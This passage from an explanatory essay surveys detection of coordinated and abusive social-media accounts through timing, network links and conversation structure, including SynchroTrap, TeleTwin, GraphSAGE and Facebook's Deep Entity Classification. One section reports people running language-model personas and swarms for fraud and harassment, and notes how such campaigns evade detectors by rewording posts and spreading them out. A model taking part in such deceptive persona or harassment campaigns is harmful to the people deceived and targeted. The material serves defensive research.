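| Page 3 | Tuesday 14:20 | Tuesday 14:25 | 5 minutes |
| Page 4 | Tuesday 14:31 | Friday 08:10 | almost 3 days |
| Page 5 | Wednesday 20:00 | – | – |
| Page 6 | – | Thursday 11:00 | – |

If a match requires likes of the same page within an hour of each other, three likes match and J = 3 / (5 + 5 − 3) = 0.43. With a ten-minute limit, only page 3 counts, and J falls to 1/9, or 0.11. With no time limit, page 4 also counts, and J rises to 4/6, or 0.67. The operator's choice of time limit can therefore determine whether the same two records look suspicious.

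Suppose the operator uses the one-hour limit and keeps links of at least 0.4. A third account, finch_20993, has a similarity of 0.5 with heron but only 0.1 with kestrel. If a cluster is any set of accounts joined by a chain of links, all three belong to the same cluster, although kestrel and finch hardly overlap. An innocent account can therefore end up in a cluster because it resembles only one member. A common alternative is community detection, which looks for groups with many links between their members and few to other accounts.

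*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists several other ways to score a pair, from simple counts to TF-IDF, a weighting that discounts popular items. If half the network shared a link, two accounts that both shared it have shown very little, whereas a link that only nine accounts ever posted is much better evidence. (Shared links come from message text, so they fail the rewording test. Shared likes, follows and internet addresses pass.)

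### SynchroTrap at Facebook

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which applied this method to all of Facebook and to Instagram. In one example, a group of 450 accounts uploaded photographs advertising diet pills. Over a week, these accounts posted in bursts from a few IP addresses, while the uploads of 450 ordinary accounts were spread across the week and came from many addresses.

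The researchers suspect that the pattern has financial causes. An attacker has a limited number of machines and often rents them by the hour. Customers on underground markets order a set number of likes or followers by a set date. Accounts that share machines or a deadline tend to act at similar times, whatever they post.

Facebook then had more than 600 million daily users, which makes about 180 quadrillion pairs to compare. SynchroTrap avoids most of these comparisons by matching only actions that have the same target or come from the same internet address. It compares accounts day by day, adds up the results over a week, drops pairs below a similarity threshold, and treats each remaining chain of linked accounts as a cluster.

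In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns:

| Action | What had to match, besides time | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a Facebook page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing an app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading a photo | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

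Facebook's security staff estimated precision by checking random samples. For three of the actions, Facebook also had other detectors, which had not caught between 76% and 98% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. SynchroTrap's recall is unknown because measuring it would require a count of the coordinated accounts it missed.

At 99% precision, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts were innocent, if the sample for page likes was representative. Other accounts were used maliciously, but their owners were victims. Among the accounts from the app campaigns that staff reviewed and classified, attackers controlled 43% through malware and 21% by tricking people into handing over their passwords.

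Cao and colleagues also set out to prove that SynchroTrap limits an attacker who owns any number of accounts. Accounts escape detection only if no two of them act in too many of the same time slots. With w slots, fewer than C(w, w/2) accounts can do this on one target, where C(w, w/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the slots. The proof is sound, but this limit is too high to be useful with the settings they give as examples. A week has 168 one-hour slots, and C(168, 84) is about 2 × 10^49. The true limit may be far lower, but the economic argument for SynchroTrap is still stronger, because spreading actions out takes attackers time and money.

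### Fans, activists and colleagues

People who know or admire one another also act at the same time. Fans watch a new video as soon as it appears, activists post at an agreed hour, and colleagues log in from the same office at nine. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) adds viral trends and memes, where shared feelings or identities draw people's attention to the same things without anyone planning it. Researchers usually define coordinated inauthentic behaviour as collaboration that is meant to deceive, but a similarity score doesn't measure intent. This is the main objection to the approach, and I don't think choosing a different threshold can fully resolve it.

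Looking for repeated coincidences helps avoid flagging fans. If two fans each like 40 pages in a week and only one of those likes coincides, on the day an album comes out, their similarity is 1/79, or about 0.01. Repetition is less helpful with activists, who may answer the same call to action every morning for a month.

Facebook's security team also ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. Above that size, almost every member of a cluster turned out to be malicious. Its other safeguards limited the damage from mistakes. Facebook gave suspected accounts a test to show that a human was present, and cancelled only the likes and follows that matched those of other accounts in the cluster.

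Those choices are better suited to detecting the sale of fake likes than harassment. Twenty accounts are enough to make one person's life miserable, but a minimum group size of 200 would miss them. Lowering it to 20 would bring in fan clubs, school classes and campaign groups. An office of 500 people would exceed even the minimum of 200, so only the similarity thresholds could keep its staff from being flagged, and Facebook kept those values secret.

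Combining several kinds of action is another safeguard. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, describes networks that merge shared reposts, shared links and similar text into one weighted connection between two accounts. It reports that these networks find influence campaigns with significantly higher precision than any one of these signals alone. This should be a better safeguard for colleagues, who share an internet address but probably not much else, than for devoted activists, who sincerely share links, slogans and timing.

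### Accounts run by language models

Copying and pasting was long the simplest way to fill a hundred accounts with messages, but it was also the easiest to detect. Kath and colleagues note that language models now let abusers produce unique, personalised messages on a large scale. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms", groups of AI agents with lasting identities that pursue a common goal, vary their tone and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. One use they foresee is harassment, in which thousands of personas attack a journalist or politician, adjust to the target's replies and appear to act spontaneously.

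Fully autonomous swarms are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that components such as memory, planning and consistent personas are already emerging, but finds no proof that such swarms are in wide use. Simpler fleets already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude models to run more than 4,700 personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

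Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms watch for improbable coordination instead of judging content, partly because platforms then don't have to decide what is true. The researchers concede that swarms can vary their posting rhythms to escape older detectors, and could learn to imitate the bursts of activity in real grassroots movements. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals and language to blend in.

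In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much such tricks help. They collected 1.07 million messages about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. They then added to this real traffic campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, with all posts written by a language model. Each channel published ten harmless posts a day as cover and, in most campaigns, four more that pushed a fictional story. The researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign, something researchers almost never know on a live platform.

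| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign is careless | AUC when the campaign adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 (channels copy one text) | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords it) |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 (posts share a link) | about chance (no link) |
| Posts in the same two-minute slots | 0.95–0.97 (all post within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
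| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, with vaguer stories) |

Only the two-minute test relies purely on behaviour, so rewording the posts didn't hurt it, but spreading them over six hours made it no better than guessing. An operator with a language model and a scheduling program can do that at no extra cost. The economic argument behind SynchroTrap is therefore weaker here than it was in 2013, at least for campaigns that can wait a few hours.

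The detector that compares meanings still worked when messages were reworded or even translated between English and Russian, but it isn't behavioural because it has to read the messages. It also performed poorly on quiet campaigns, despite its respectable AUC. On average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

The scoring formula shows why. In early tests, raw counts of similar posts put large news channels at the top, because newsrooms that cover the same events inevitably publish similar things. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divided the number of matching posts by the channels' output:

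w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. Suppose each campaign post matches one post from every other campaign channel and the cover posts match nothing. With four campaign posts out of 14 a day, each link is 4/14, or 0.29, and the score is 1.43. With one out of 11, each link is 0.09 and the score is 0.45. Among the real channels the researchers measured, the median score was 0.14 and one in ten scored above 0.44. Channels with four campaign posts a day therefore stand out clearly, but those with one score about the same as the most repetitive real channels.

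When its threshold was low enough to find 80% of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, the meaning-based detector also wrongly flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. That rate was 30% for channels about alternative geopolitics and 27% for those aligned with Iran, but 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording, tested during the Iran–Israel war of June 2025, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their exact figures mean little, but the overall pattern supports the old objection about activists that communities whose members repeat one another look like campaigns.

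Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated part of the experiment in a simulated Telegram, where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Every detector failed. All the channels reacted to the same headlines in the same model's style, and the median score of an ordinary channel rose from 0.14 to 6.1. Real people are more varied, but more and more of them write with the help of language models. This could slowly make meaning-based detection harder, though it would not change the timing of their posts.

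### Linked accounts at an AI company

AI companies also face abuse from customer accounts that act together. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use of it, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

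DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks the operators were spreading work across accounts to get more done and to avoid detection. If so, the attempt to avoid detection produced some of the evidence. Anthropic then used internet addresses and request metadata to help identify the company behind each campaign. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types and came in by different routes.

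Anthropic looked at what the prompts asked for as well as how the accounts behaved. Its example is a request for expert data analysis, which is unremarkable on its own but stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. The February statement shows that such signals can expose a large operation, but it is little evidence of their precision because it gives no figure for ordinary customers wrongly linked to a campaign.

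By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which a simple limit on activity might catch. Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. Almost any activity limit would have missed these accounts, and each one would have looked like a light user on its own.

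Linked accounts may have nothing in common except their supplier, so finding a cluster does not necessarily identify who is behind it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. All three companies were apparently buying access from the same resellers. One reseller's network, described in the February statement, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

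## Position in the social network

An AI company has to use timing or payment details to infer which of its customers are connected. Social networks record connections more directly, because their users follow, befriend and repost one another. These connections can help identify abusive users without anyone reading their messages.

An account's connections can help identify abusive users partly because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect with one another. If racists mostly repost other racists, an account that has reposted forty known racists is suspicious whatever its own posts contain. Another reason is that people control only their own side of a link. The invented account kestrel_40718 could send 612 friend requests, but other people chose whether to accept them, and it ended up with 31 friends. Rewording its messages would not change who those friends are.

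*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) defines homophily as the probability that a link joins two accounts in the same group. Five invented accounts show how to compute it:

| Account | Has used a term from a list of hate terms | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | B |
| B | yes | A and E |
| C | no | A and B |
| D | no | C |
| E | no | nobody |

Suppose someone reads all five profiles and judges A, B and C hateful. Four of the six links then join accounts of the same kind, so homophily is 4/6, or 0.67. Random links would average 0.40, since 8 of the 20 possible links join accounts of the same kind. The raw figure means little without this comparison, because random links would score about 0.98 in a network where 99% of accounts are ordinary.

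The kind of link matters too. A repost usually signals agreement, but people often reply to those they disagree with. *ControBench* (2026) reports that opinion homophily was close to zero or negative among people who commented on one another's posts about three controversial topics. Follower links do not always connect similar users either. *The Community Archive* (2026) compared a follower network on X (formerly Twitter) with a network that joined users who wrote about similar topics. The two did not match, and the paper rejected topic homophily for that group of users.

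### Spreading suspicion along reposts

Ribeiro and colleagues used homophily to decide which Twitter profiles to read. They started with people who had used any of 23 terms that rarely appear outside hate speech, such as "holohoax", and then treated users connected to those people as more suspect. A random sample would have included very few hateful users, and searching only for obvious slurs would have missed people who write in code or avoid offensive words.

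Each user of a listed term starts with a score of 1 and everyone else with 0. The scores then change in rounds:

p(t) = T p(t−1)

Here p(t) is the column of all scores after round t, and T is a table of weights with one row per account. Each row divides a total weight of 1 equally between the account itself and everyone it has reposted. An account's new score is therefore the average of its own old score and the old scores of the accounts it reposts. For the five invented accounts, two rounds give:

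| Account | Weights on A, B, C, D, E | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| D | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C's score overtakes B's, although B has used a listed term and C never has. Suspicion takes two rounds to reach D, because D reposts only C. E stays at 0 even though B reposts E, because suspicion passes only to the person who reposts. Nobody can therefore raise a stranger's score by reposting them. The researchers stopped after two rounds because further averaging would move all the scores towards a single value. In this example that value is 0, because E's score never changes and everyone else is connected to E, directly or through others.

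The links in this procedure pass the rewording test, but the starting scores don't. If A and B had misspelt the listed terms, all five accounts would have stayed at 0. An operator could avoid the problem by starting from accounts that moderators have already banned.

There is decent evidence that the scores track hatefulness. In *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2021) applied a version of the rule to Gab, a loosely moderated network that resembles Twitter. They sorted users into three tiers by score and had two experienced annotators judge 300 users from each. Among the users they agreed on, the annotators judged 21% of the low tier, 46% of the middle tier and 90% of the high tier hateful. A word search would probably have found many of the high-tier users anyway, because the scoring started from accounts with at least ten posts containing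 slurs.

### Hateful users on Twitter

For the Twitter study, Ribeiro and colleagues crawled the repost network in the first week of October 2017, following links at random with occasional random jumps. They collected 100,386 users, 2,286,592 repost links and up to 200 recent tweets per user. They then computed the scores and divided the users into four strata, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. (In the example, E falls into the lowest stratum, D into the second, B into the third, and A and C into the highest.) They drew up to 1,500 users at random from each stratum. Crowd workers read the resulting 4,972 profiles and judged 544 of the users hateful.

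The hateful users had newer accounts, followed more people per day, tweeted more often, left shorter gaps between tweets and liked more of other people's tweets. They used fewer words related to hate, anger and violence than ordinary users, and more related to love and swearing, which helps explain why word lists miss them. The people they reposted also had newer and busier accounts than those ordinary users reposted. In *Like Sheep Among Wolves*, an earlier version of the study, Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) took this resemblance as a sign of strong homophily.

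Hateful users also reposted one another often. Of their reposts, 41.5% were of posts by other users whom the crowd workers had judged hateful, though such users made up only about 0.5% of the network. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that hateful users were 71 times more likely to repost another hateful user than that share would suggest.

The direction of this finding is believable, but the ratio is unreliable. The 0.5% includes only the 544 hateful users among the profiles that annotators read, and the other 95,414 profiles went unread. If 1% of those belonged to hateful users, hateful users would make up about 1.5% of the network, and the ratio could not exceed 67 even if they reposted only each other. The researchers also chose whom to annotate partly by position in this network, which probably made the labelled hateful users look more tightly connected than hateful users in general.

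Comparing suspended users with active ones is more reliable, because the researchers could check whether every user had been suspended. Suspended users sent 7.5% of their reposts to other suspended users, while active users sent 0.65% of theirs to suspended users. The ratio is still large, at about 11, but it describes the accounts Twitter chose to suspend rather than hateful users specifically.

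The researchers then tested whether links help a detector. They compared gradient-boosted decision trees with GraphSAGE, a neural network that also uses the accounts around the one it is classifying:

| Method | Input | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Word vectors | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Gradient boosting | Word vectors, activity, centrality | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| GraphSAGE | Word vectors, repost links | 0.949 | 0.659 |
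| GraphSAGE | Word vectors, activity, centrality, repost links | 0.954 | 0.670 |

Both versions of GraphSAGE received the average word vector of each user's tweets, and word vectors represent what words mean. The experiment therefore compares text with text plus links, not text with behaviour, although the paper's abstract presents the result as a graph method with an AUC of 95% beating content-based methods with 88%. The researchers did not test a version that used only links.

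Adding the links still cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 11.6% to about 5%, and for suspended accounts it raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.93. Some of this gain may come from the additional text, because GraphSAGE also uses the word vectors of the accounts around a user. Activity and centrality, which are behavioural, added almost nothing to either method.

### How GraphSAGE builds an embedding

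*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) introduced GraphSAGE as a way to compute node embeddings, the summaries of network position that TIES also uses. It can combine an account's neighbours in several ways, of which averaging is the easiest to follow. Take an invented account that posts twice a day and that nobody has blocked this week:

1. Write down the account's own features, here posts per day and blocks this week: (2, 0).
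2. Pick a fixed number of neighbours at random, so that an account with a million followers takes no longer to process than one with thirty. Suppose the program picks three, with features (8, 3), (6, 2) and (4, 1).
3. Average them: (6, 2).
4. Place the account's own features next to the average: (2, 0, 6, 2).
5. Multiply by a table of weights and replace any negative result with zero. If the weights produce 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.0 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the new list is (2.0, 1.0).
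6. Divide the list by its length, √5, to get (0.89, 0.45).

The second number is now well above zero, although nobody has blocked this account, because people have blocked its neighbours.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula:

h_v(k) = σ(W(k) · [h_v(k−1), mean of h_u(k−1)])

Here h_v(k) is the list for account v after round k, the mean runs over the sampled neighbours u, W(k) is the table of weights for that round, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. After every account has gone through the first round, the second round repeats the steps with the new lists in place of the original features. Each neighbour's list now reflects its own neighbours, so the result covers accounts two links away. A last layer turns the final list into a probability, and training sets all the weights.

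Like the diffusion rule, GraphSAGE averages over neighbours, but it passes along many numbers instead of a single score, and its weights are learned from examples instead of fixed. It also keeps an account's own features separate from its neighbours' average, so training can produce weights that respond to a mismatch between the two. All accounts share the same weights, so an operator can apply them to an account that joined after training.

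### Links alone against words alone

Das and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the Twitter study. To test links alone, without any messages, they used DeepWalk, an older way of computing node embeddings. From each account, DeepWalk takes ten random walks of 80 steps along the links and records the accounts it passes. It then treats each walk as a sentence and each account as a word, and applies a language-processing technique that gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Accounts in the same part of the network therefore get similar lists, which go into a logistic regression.

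The researchers used Ribeiro and colleagues' Twitter data and 798 labelled users from Gab. The table gives the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for hateful users and the F1 for everyone else:

| Input | Method | Twitter, trained on 5% of labels | Twitter, trained on 80% | Gab, trained on 5% | Gab, trained on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | doc2vec | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.733 | 0.781 |
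| Links | DeepWalk | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.652 | 0.734 |
| Both | AGNN | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.791 | 0.833 |

(Doc2vec turns all of a user's posts into 100 numbers. AGNN resembles GraphSAGE but gives some neighbours more weight than others.)

On Twitter, methods that used only links between accounts did better than methods that used only text. With plenty of labels, the method that used both was barely better than DeepWalk, which uses only links. On Gab, text alone worked better than links alone. The Twitter links were reposts and the Gab links were follows, which may partly explain the difference, because people can follow an account without endorsing it. The text methods date from 2021 or earlier, and a current language model would probably do better with the same posts.

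A simpler method would have done about as well as DeepWalk on Gab. Labelling everyone in the high diffusion tier hateful and everyone else ordinary gives a macro F1 of about 0.75 on the same 798 users, although this method has the advantage of starting from a list of slurs.

One of Das and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing what happens when users reword their posts. They took the hateful Gab users in the test set, replaced each one's word profile with the average profile of ordinary users, and left the links unchanged. AGNN still recognised 51% of the hateful users it had recognised before. This change is harsher than respelling a few insults because it makes all of the user's own posts look ordinary, though the neighbours' words stayed the same. When ordinary users were given the average hateful profile instead, AGNN classified only 7% of them correctly, so their links did little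 to protect them from being classified as hateful.

The researchers also examined errors in samples of at most 20 users. When AGNN caught a hateful user that doc2vec missed, on average seven of the ten neighbours that most influenced the result were hateful. When AGNN failed and doc2vec succeeded, six of the ten were not hateful. A hateful person who mostly connects with ordinary people is therefore hard to detect from their connections, and an ordinary person can be suspected because they are connected to hateful users.

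Links helped most when a detector trained on Gab was tested on Twitter. In that test, doc2vec, which used only words, had a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.45 for hateful users. AGNN, which used both words and links, reached 0.58 and 0.50. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to Twitter users who swear and use slurs without being hateful. When trained on Twitter and tested on Gab, the two methods did about equally well, with macro F1 scores of 0.75 for AGNN and 0.77 for doc2vec.

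### Deep Entity Classification at Facebook

Facebook's detector, Deep Entity Classification, relies even more on an account's surroundings. It uses only the features of what the account is connected to and ignores the account's own. These connections include friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. For instance, a group has a number of members, and an internet address has a country and a list of accounts that registered from it.

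The program follows links outwards from the account and summarises what it finds. For numerical features, it computes the minimum, maximum, mean, variance, and 25th and 75th percentiles. For categorical features, such as country, it computes the number of different values, the share of the most common one and how evenly the values are spread. Then it goes one link further, to friends of friends or to the members of a friend's groups, and summarises again. Applying every summary to every feature along every route gives more than 20,000 numbers per account. To limit the work, the program samples at most 50 neighbours for each number and draws a new sample whenever it re-examines the account.

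Suppose five of kestrel_40718's friends have accounts that are 3, 6, 8, 11 and 2,000 days old. Their mean age is 406 days, which does not look suspicious, but the 75th percentile is 11 days. Befriending one old account raises the mean a lot but barely changes the percentile, so using several summary statistics makes an easy disguise less effective.

Xu and colleagues argue that such features are hard to manipulate because they describe other people. A spammer can easily send fewer friend requests, but cannot control how many their friends send, let alone their friends' friends. A spammer who befriends many real people to blend in will collect refusals, which other detectors flag. An attacker could instead create a large group of fake accounts that befriend one another. If the group has no links to the rest of Facebook, its isolation is suspicious, and if it has such links, real people's data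 enters the features at the second step. The attacker also doesn't know what a comparable group of real friends looks like in Facebook's data.

This reasoning is strongest for fake accounts, which have to build their connections from scratch. Stolen accounts come with their owners' real friends, and harassers who use their own accounts have real friends too. Xu and colleagues exclude these harassers from their study, saying that they are relatively few and that other systems deal with them. The paper is therefore good evidence about spam and fraud, but offers very little evidence about bullying.

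Training a program on 20,000 features takes far more examples than the 240,000 that human reviewers had labelled, so Facebook trains the detector in two stages. In the first, a neural network uses all the features to predict labels for four kinds of abuse that are approximate but easy to obtain. Its layers narrow from 512 units to 64 and then to 32. The engineers then discard its predictions and keep the 32 numbers from the last of these layers, which condense the useful information in the original features. In the second stage, seven small decision trees use those 32 numbers to predict the human reviewers' labels, and 240,000 examples are enough because there are so few inputs.

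Xu and colleagues also tested a conventional detector that used about 100 features of the account's own behaviour. Its AUC was only 0.81, and it could not reach a precision of 0.95 at any threshold, whereas the full system caught half of the abusive accounts at that precision. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the conventional detector was trained only on the human labels.

To measure Deep Entity Classification's effect on Facebook as a whole, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day for a month. On average, 3.8% of accounts were abusive, or 5.2% when accounts that only the system had caught were included. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate that it reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27%. The true reduction was smaller if attackers opened new accounts to replace the ones they lost, because some of the removed accounts would then never have existed without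 the system. Precision stayed above 0.97 during a month of live use. The system used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but the accounts it removed would have used more.

The researchers saw no sign of attackers adapting during the month, although they had adapted to some earlier detectors within hours. But a month is short, and these are the company's own figures from 2021 or earlier.

### Results on unfamiliar data

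Much of the newer research looks for bots, using graph neural networks, the family of methods to which GraphSAGE belongs. They do well when the test accounts come from the same dataset as the training accounts. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, report accuracies of up to 87% on TwiBot-20, a standard collection of Twitter accounts from 2020. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained the same kinds of detector on a dataset from 2015 and tested them on the 2020 accounts:

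| Detector | Trained and tested on 2020 data (Bu and colleagues) | Trained on 2015 data, tested on 2020 data (Qiao and colleagues) | The same, with new account descriptions (Qiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.8% | 56.1% | 79.1% |
| GAT | 83.2% | 64.0% | 79.2% |
| BotRGCN | 86.8% | 62.7% | 79.5% |
| RGT | 87.4% | 69.9% | 79.6% |

Each detector lost between 17 and 24 percentage points on unfamiliar data, although the two teams' set-ups may have differed in other ways. The losses were also unpredictable. GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 15 points over five runs.

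The graph probably contributed little to the improved scores in the last column. Qiao and colleagues trained a language model on 13 bot datasets to ignore differences between the datasets, then used it to turn each account's profile and a summary of its posts into a list of numbers. They gave those lists to the graph detectors. All four detectors scored within half a point of one another, and the language model scored 79.8% with no graph, so links added nothing to the trained model's results on this test. The model did equally well from profile records alone, without the summaries of posts.

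Homophily may be less useful for detecting bots, because many of them deliberately interact with ordinary people. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *BotTrans* that averaging over such a neighbourhood makes a bot look human. Their detector partly reverses the usual assumption and treats an account as more suspicious the less it resembles its neighbours. They also trained an existing detector on each of ten networks and tested it on each of the others. The best training network depended on the test network and was hard to predict.

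*Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided a dataset of accounts into ten communities and found that, even within this one dataset, ordinary graph detectors carried over poorly from one community to another. Its own method, designed for bots with human neighbours, improved average accuracy by 1.71%.

Accounts run by language models may weaken the signal further. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that toxic accounts in a social network of AI agents were less inclined to link to one another than toxic people were in two human datasets. Bu and colleagues simulated bots whose links resembled those of real people. In a test where half the accounts were human, graph detectors trained on real Twitter data classified only 60% to 77% of accounts correctly.

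## Who replies to whom in a conversation

Reposts and friendships are lasting ties that help little in deciding whether a particular message is abusive. A chat room also forms a temporary network of who is talking to whom. In *Conversational Networks For Automatic Online Moderation*, Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues (2019) used such networks to judge single messages in the chat of SpaceOrigin, a French online role-playing game, while ignoring almost everything the players wrote. They expected abuse to change the conversation around it, partly because Cheng and colleagues had found that antisocial posts draw more replies.

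### From a chat log to a network

SpaceOrigin's chat log is a single stream of messages with no record of whom each one answers, so the program has to guess:

1. Take the message to be judged and an equal number of messages from before and after it. The best results came from 1,350 messages in total.
2. Slide a window of ten messages along this stretch, one message at a time. Players could see up to ten earlier messages without scrolling, so the window roughly matches what the author of its last message had on screen.
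3. List the other people who posted in the window, most recent first. The program assumes that the last message was meant for them.
4. If the last message mentions anyone by username, move that person to the top of the list, or add them if they posted nothing in the window.
5. Draw a link from the author to each person on the list, with more weight for those nearer the top. If the link already exists, add the new weight to the old.

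The weights from one message always add up to 1. In the version with the best results, the first receiver gets 60% of the total, the second gets 60% of what remains, and so on, and the last takes whatever is left. For receiver i of N, that gives:

weight = 0.6 × 0.4^(i−1) if i < N, and 0.4^(N−1) if i = N

Suppose an invented player, Ana, writes "go away Eli". Among the nine messages before hers, Ben's is the most recent, then Caro's, then Dev's, and Eli has posted nothing. The third column shows the weights of Ana's four links, and the last column shows what happens if she spells the name "E l i" and the program fails to recognise it:

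| Receiver | Reason for position | Weight | Weight with the name disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | Named in the message | 0.600 | no link |
| Ben | Posted most recently | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| Caro | Posted before Ben | 0.096 | 0.240 |
| Dev | Posted before Caro | 0.064 | 0.160 |

The method therefore doesn't quite pass the rewording test, because it still reads usernames inside messages. This probably has little effect on the results, which hardly changed when Papegnies and colleagues gave every receiver the same weight, making the order of the list irrelevant. On a service that records replies and mentions separately from the text, the program wouldn't need to search messages for names.

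### Measuring the conversation

The program builds three networks for each message. One covers the conversation up to and including the message, another covers the message and everything after it, and the third covers both parts. The program computes 153 measures for each network, or 459 per message. Some measures describe the author's position in the network, and others describe the conversation as a whole.

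Strength is the total weight of a person's links. Each message adds a total weight of 1, divided among its author's outgoing links, so an author's outgoing strength is in effect the number of messages they wrote during the stretch. Reciprocity is the share of links that run in both directions, and it is low when people write to others who never write back.

Coreness is high for people in a group whose members have many contacts with each other. To find everyone with a coreness of at least five, an analyst removes people with fewer than five contacts, then repeats this among those who remain until nobody else drops out. A player whose twenty contacts talk to nobody else has a coreness of only 1, while someone in an argument where many people reply to each other scores much higher. Another measure, closeness, is high for people who are only a few links away from everyone else.

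These numbers go into a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples.

### Results on SpaceOrigin

The game's database held 4,029,343 messages. Players had reported 779 of these, written by 226 people, as abusive, and moderators had agreed. The researchers could recover the surrounding conversation for 655 of the abusive messages. They added 1,890 randomly chosen messages that moderators had not confirmed as abusive, so about a quarter of the final dataset was abusive.

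With all 459 measures, the detector reached an F1 score of 83.89 out of 100. With ten selected measures, it scored 82.65, and the computing time fell from 158 seconds per message to 0.02. The paper gives two scores for the team's earlier text-based system: 72.1 in its discussion of previous work and 76.50 in its table of results. The network-based detector beat both, but the earlier system was a fairly basic text classifier from 2017.

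The most useful measures included the number of people in the conversation, closeness, reciprocity after the message, and the author's strength and coreness. Conversations around abusive messages typically involved about 40 people. People who wrote abusive messages were closer to the other participants than ordinary authors were, and the other participants were also closer to one another. Papegnies and colleagues suggest that people pile on after an abusive remark, which makes everyone in the conversation more closely connected.

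Conversation size may explain some of this result. Many of the ordinary messages came from conversations with fewer than five people, so the detector could gain a good deal by telling large conversations from small ones. The researchers reply that reciprocity also separated the groups and was only partly correlated with the number of people. That shows that size was not the whole explanation, but not how much of the result it accounts for. Pairing messages from conversations of equal size, as Cheng and colleagues paired equally active users, would have been a good check.

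The detector may also have recognised conversations from its training data, much as Founta and colleagues' network could have recognised users. Some players sent several abusive messages in quick succession. These messages share most of their surrounding conversation, so the conversation networks built from them are almost identical. The paper doesn't mention keeping messages from the same conversation together when dividing them between training and testing.

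### Acting early or waiting for reactions

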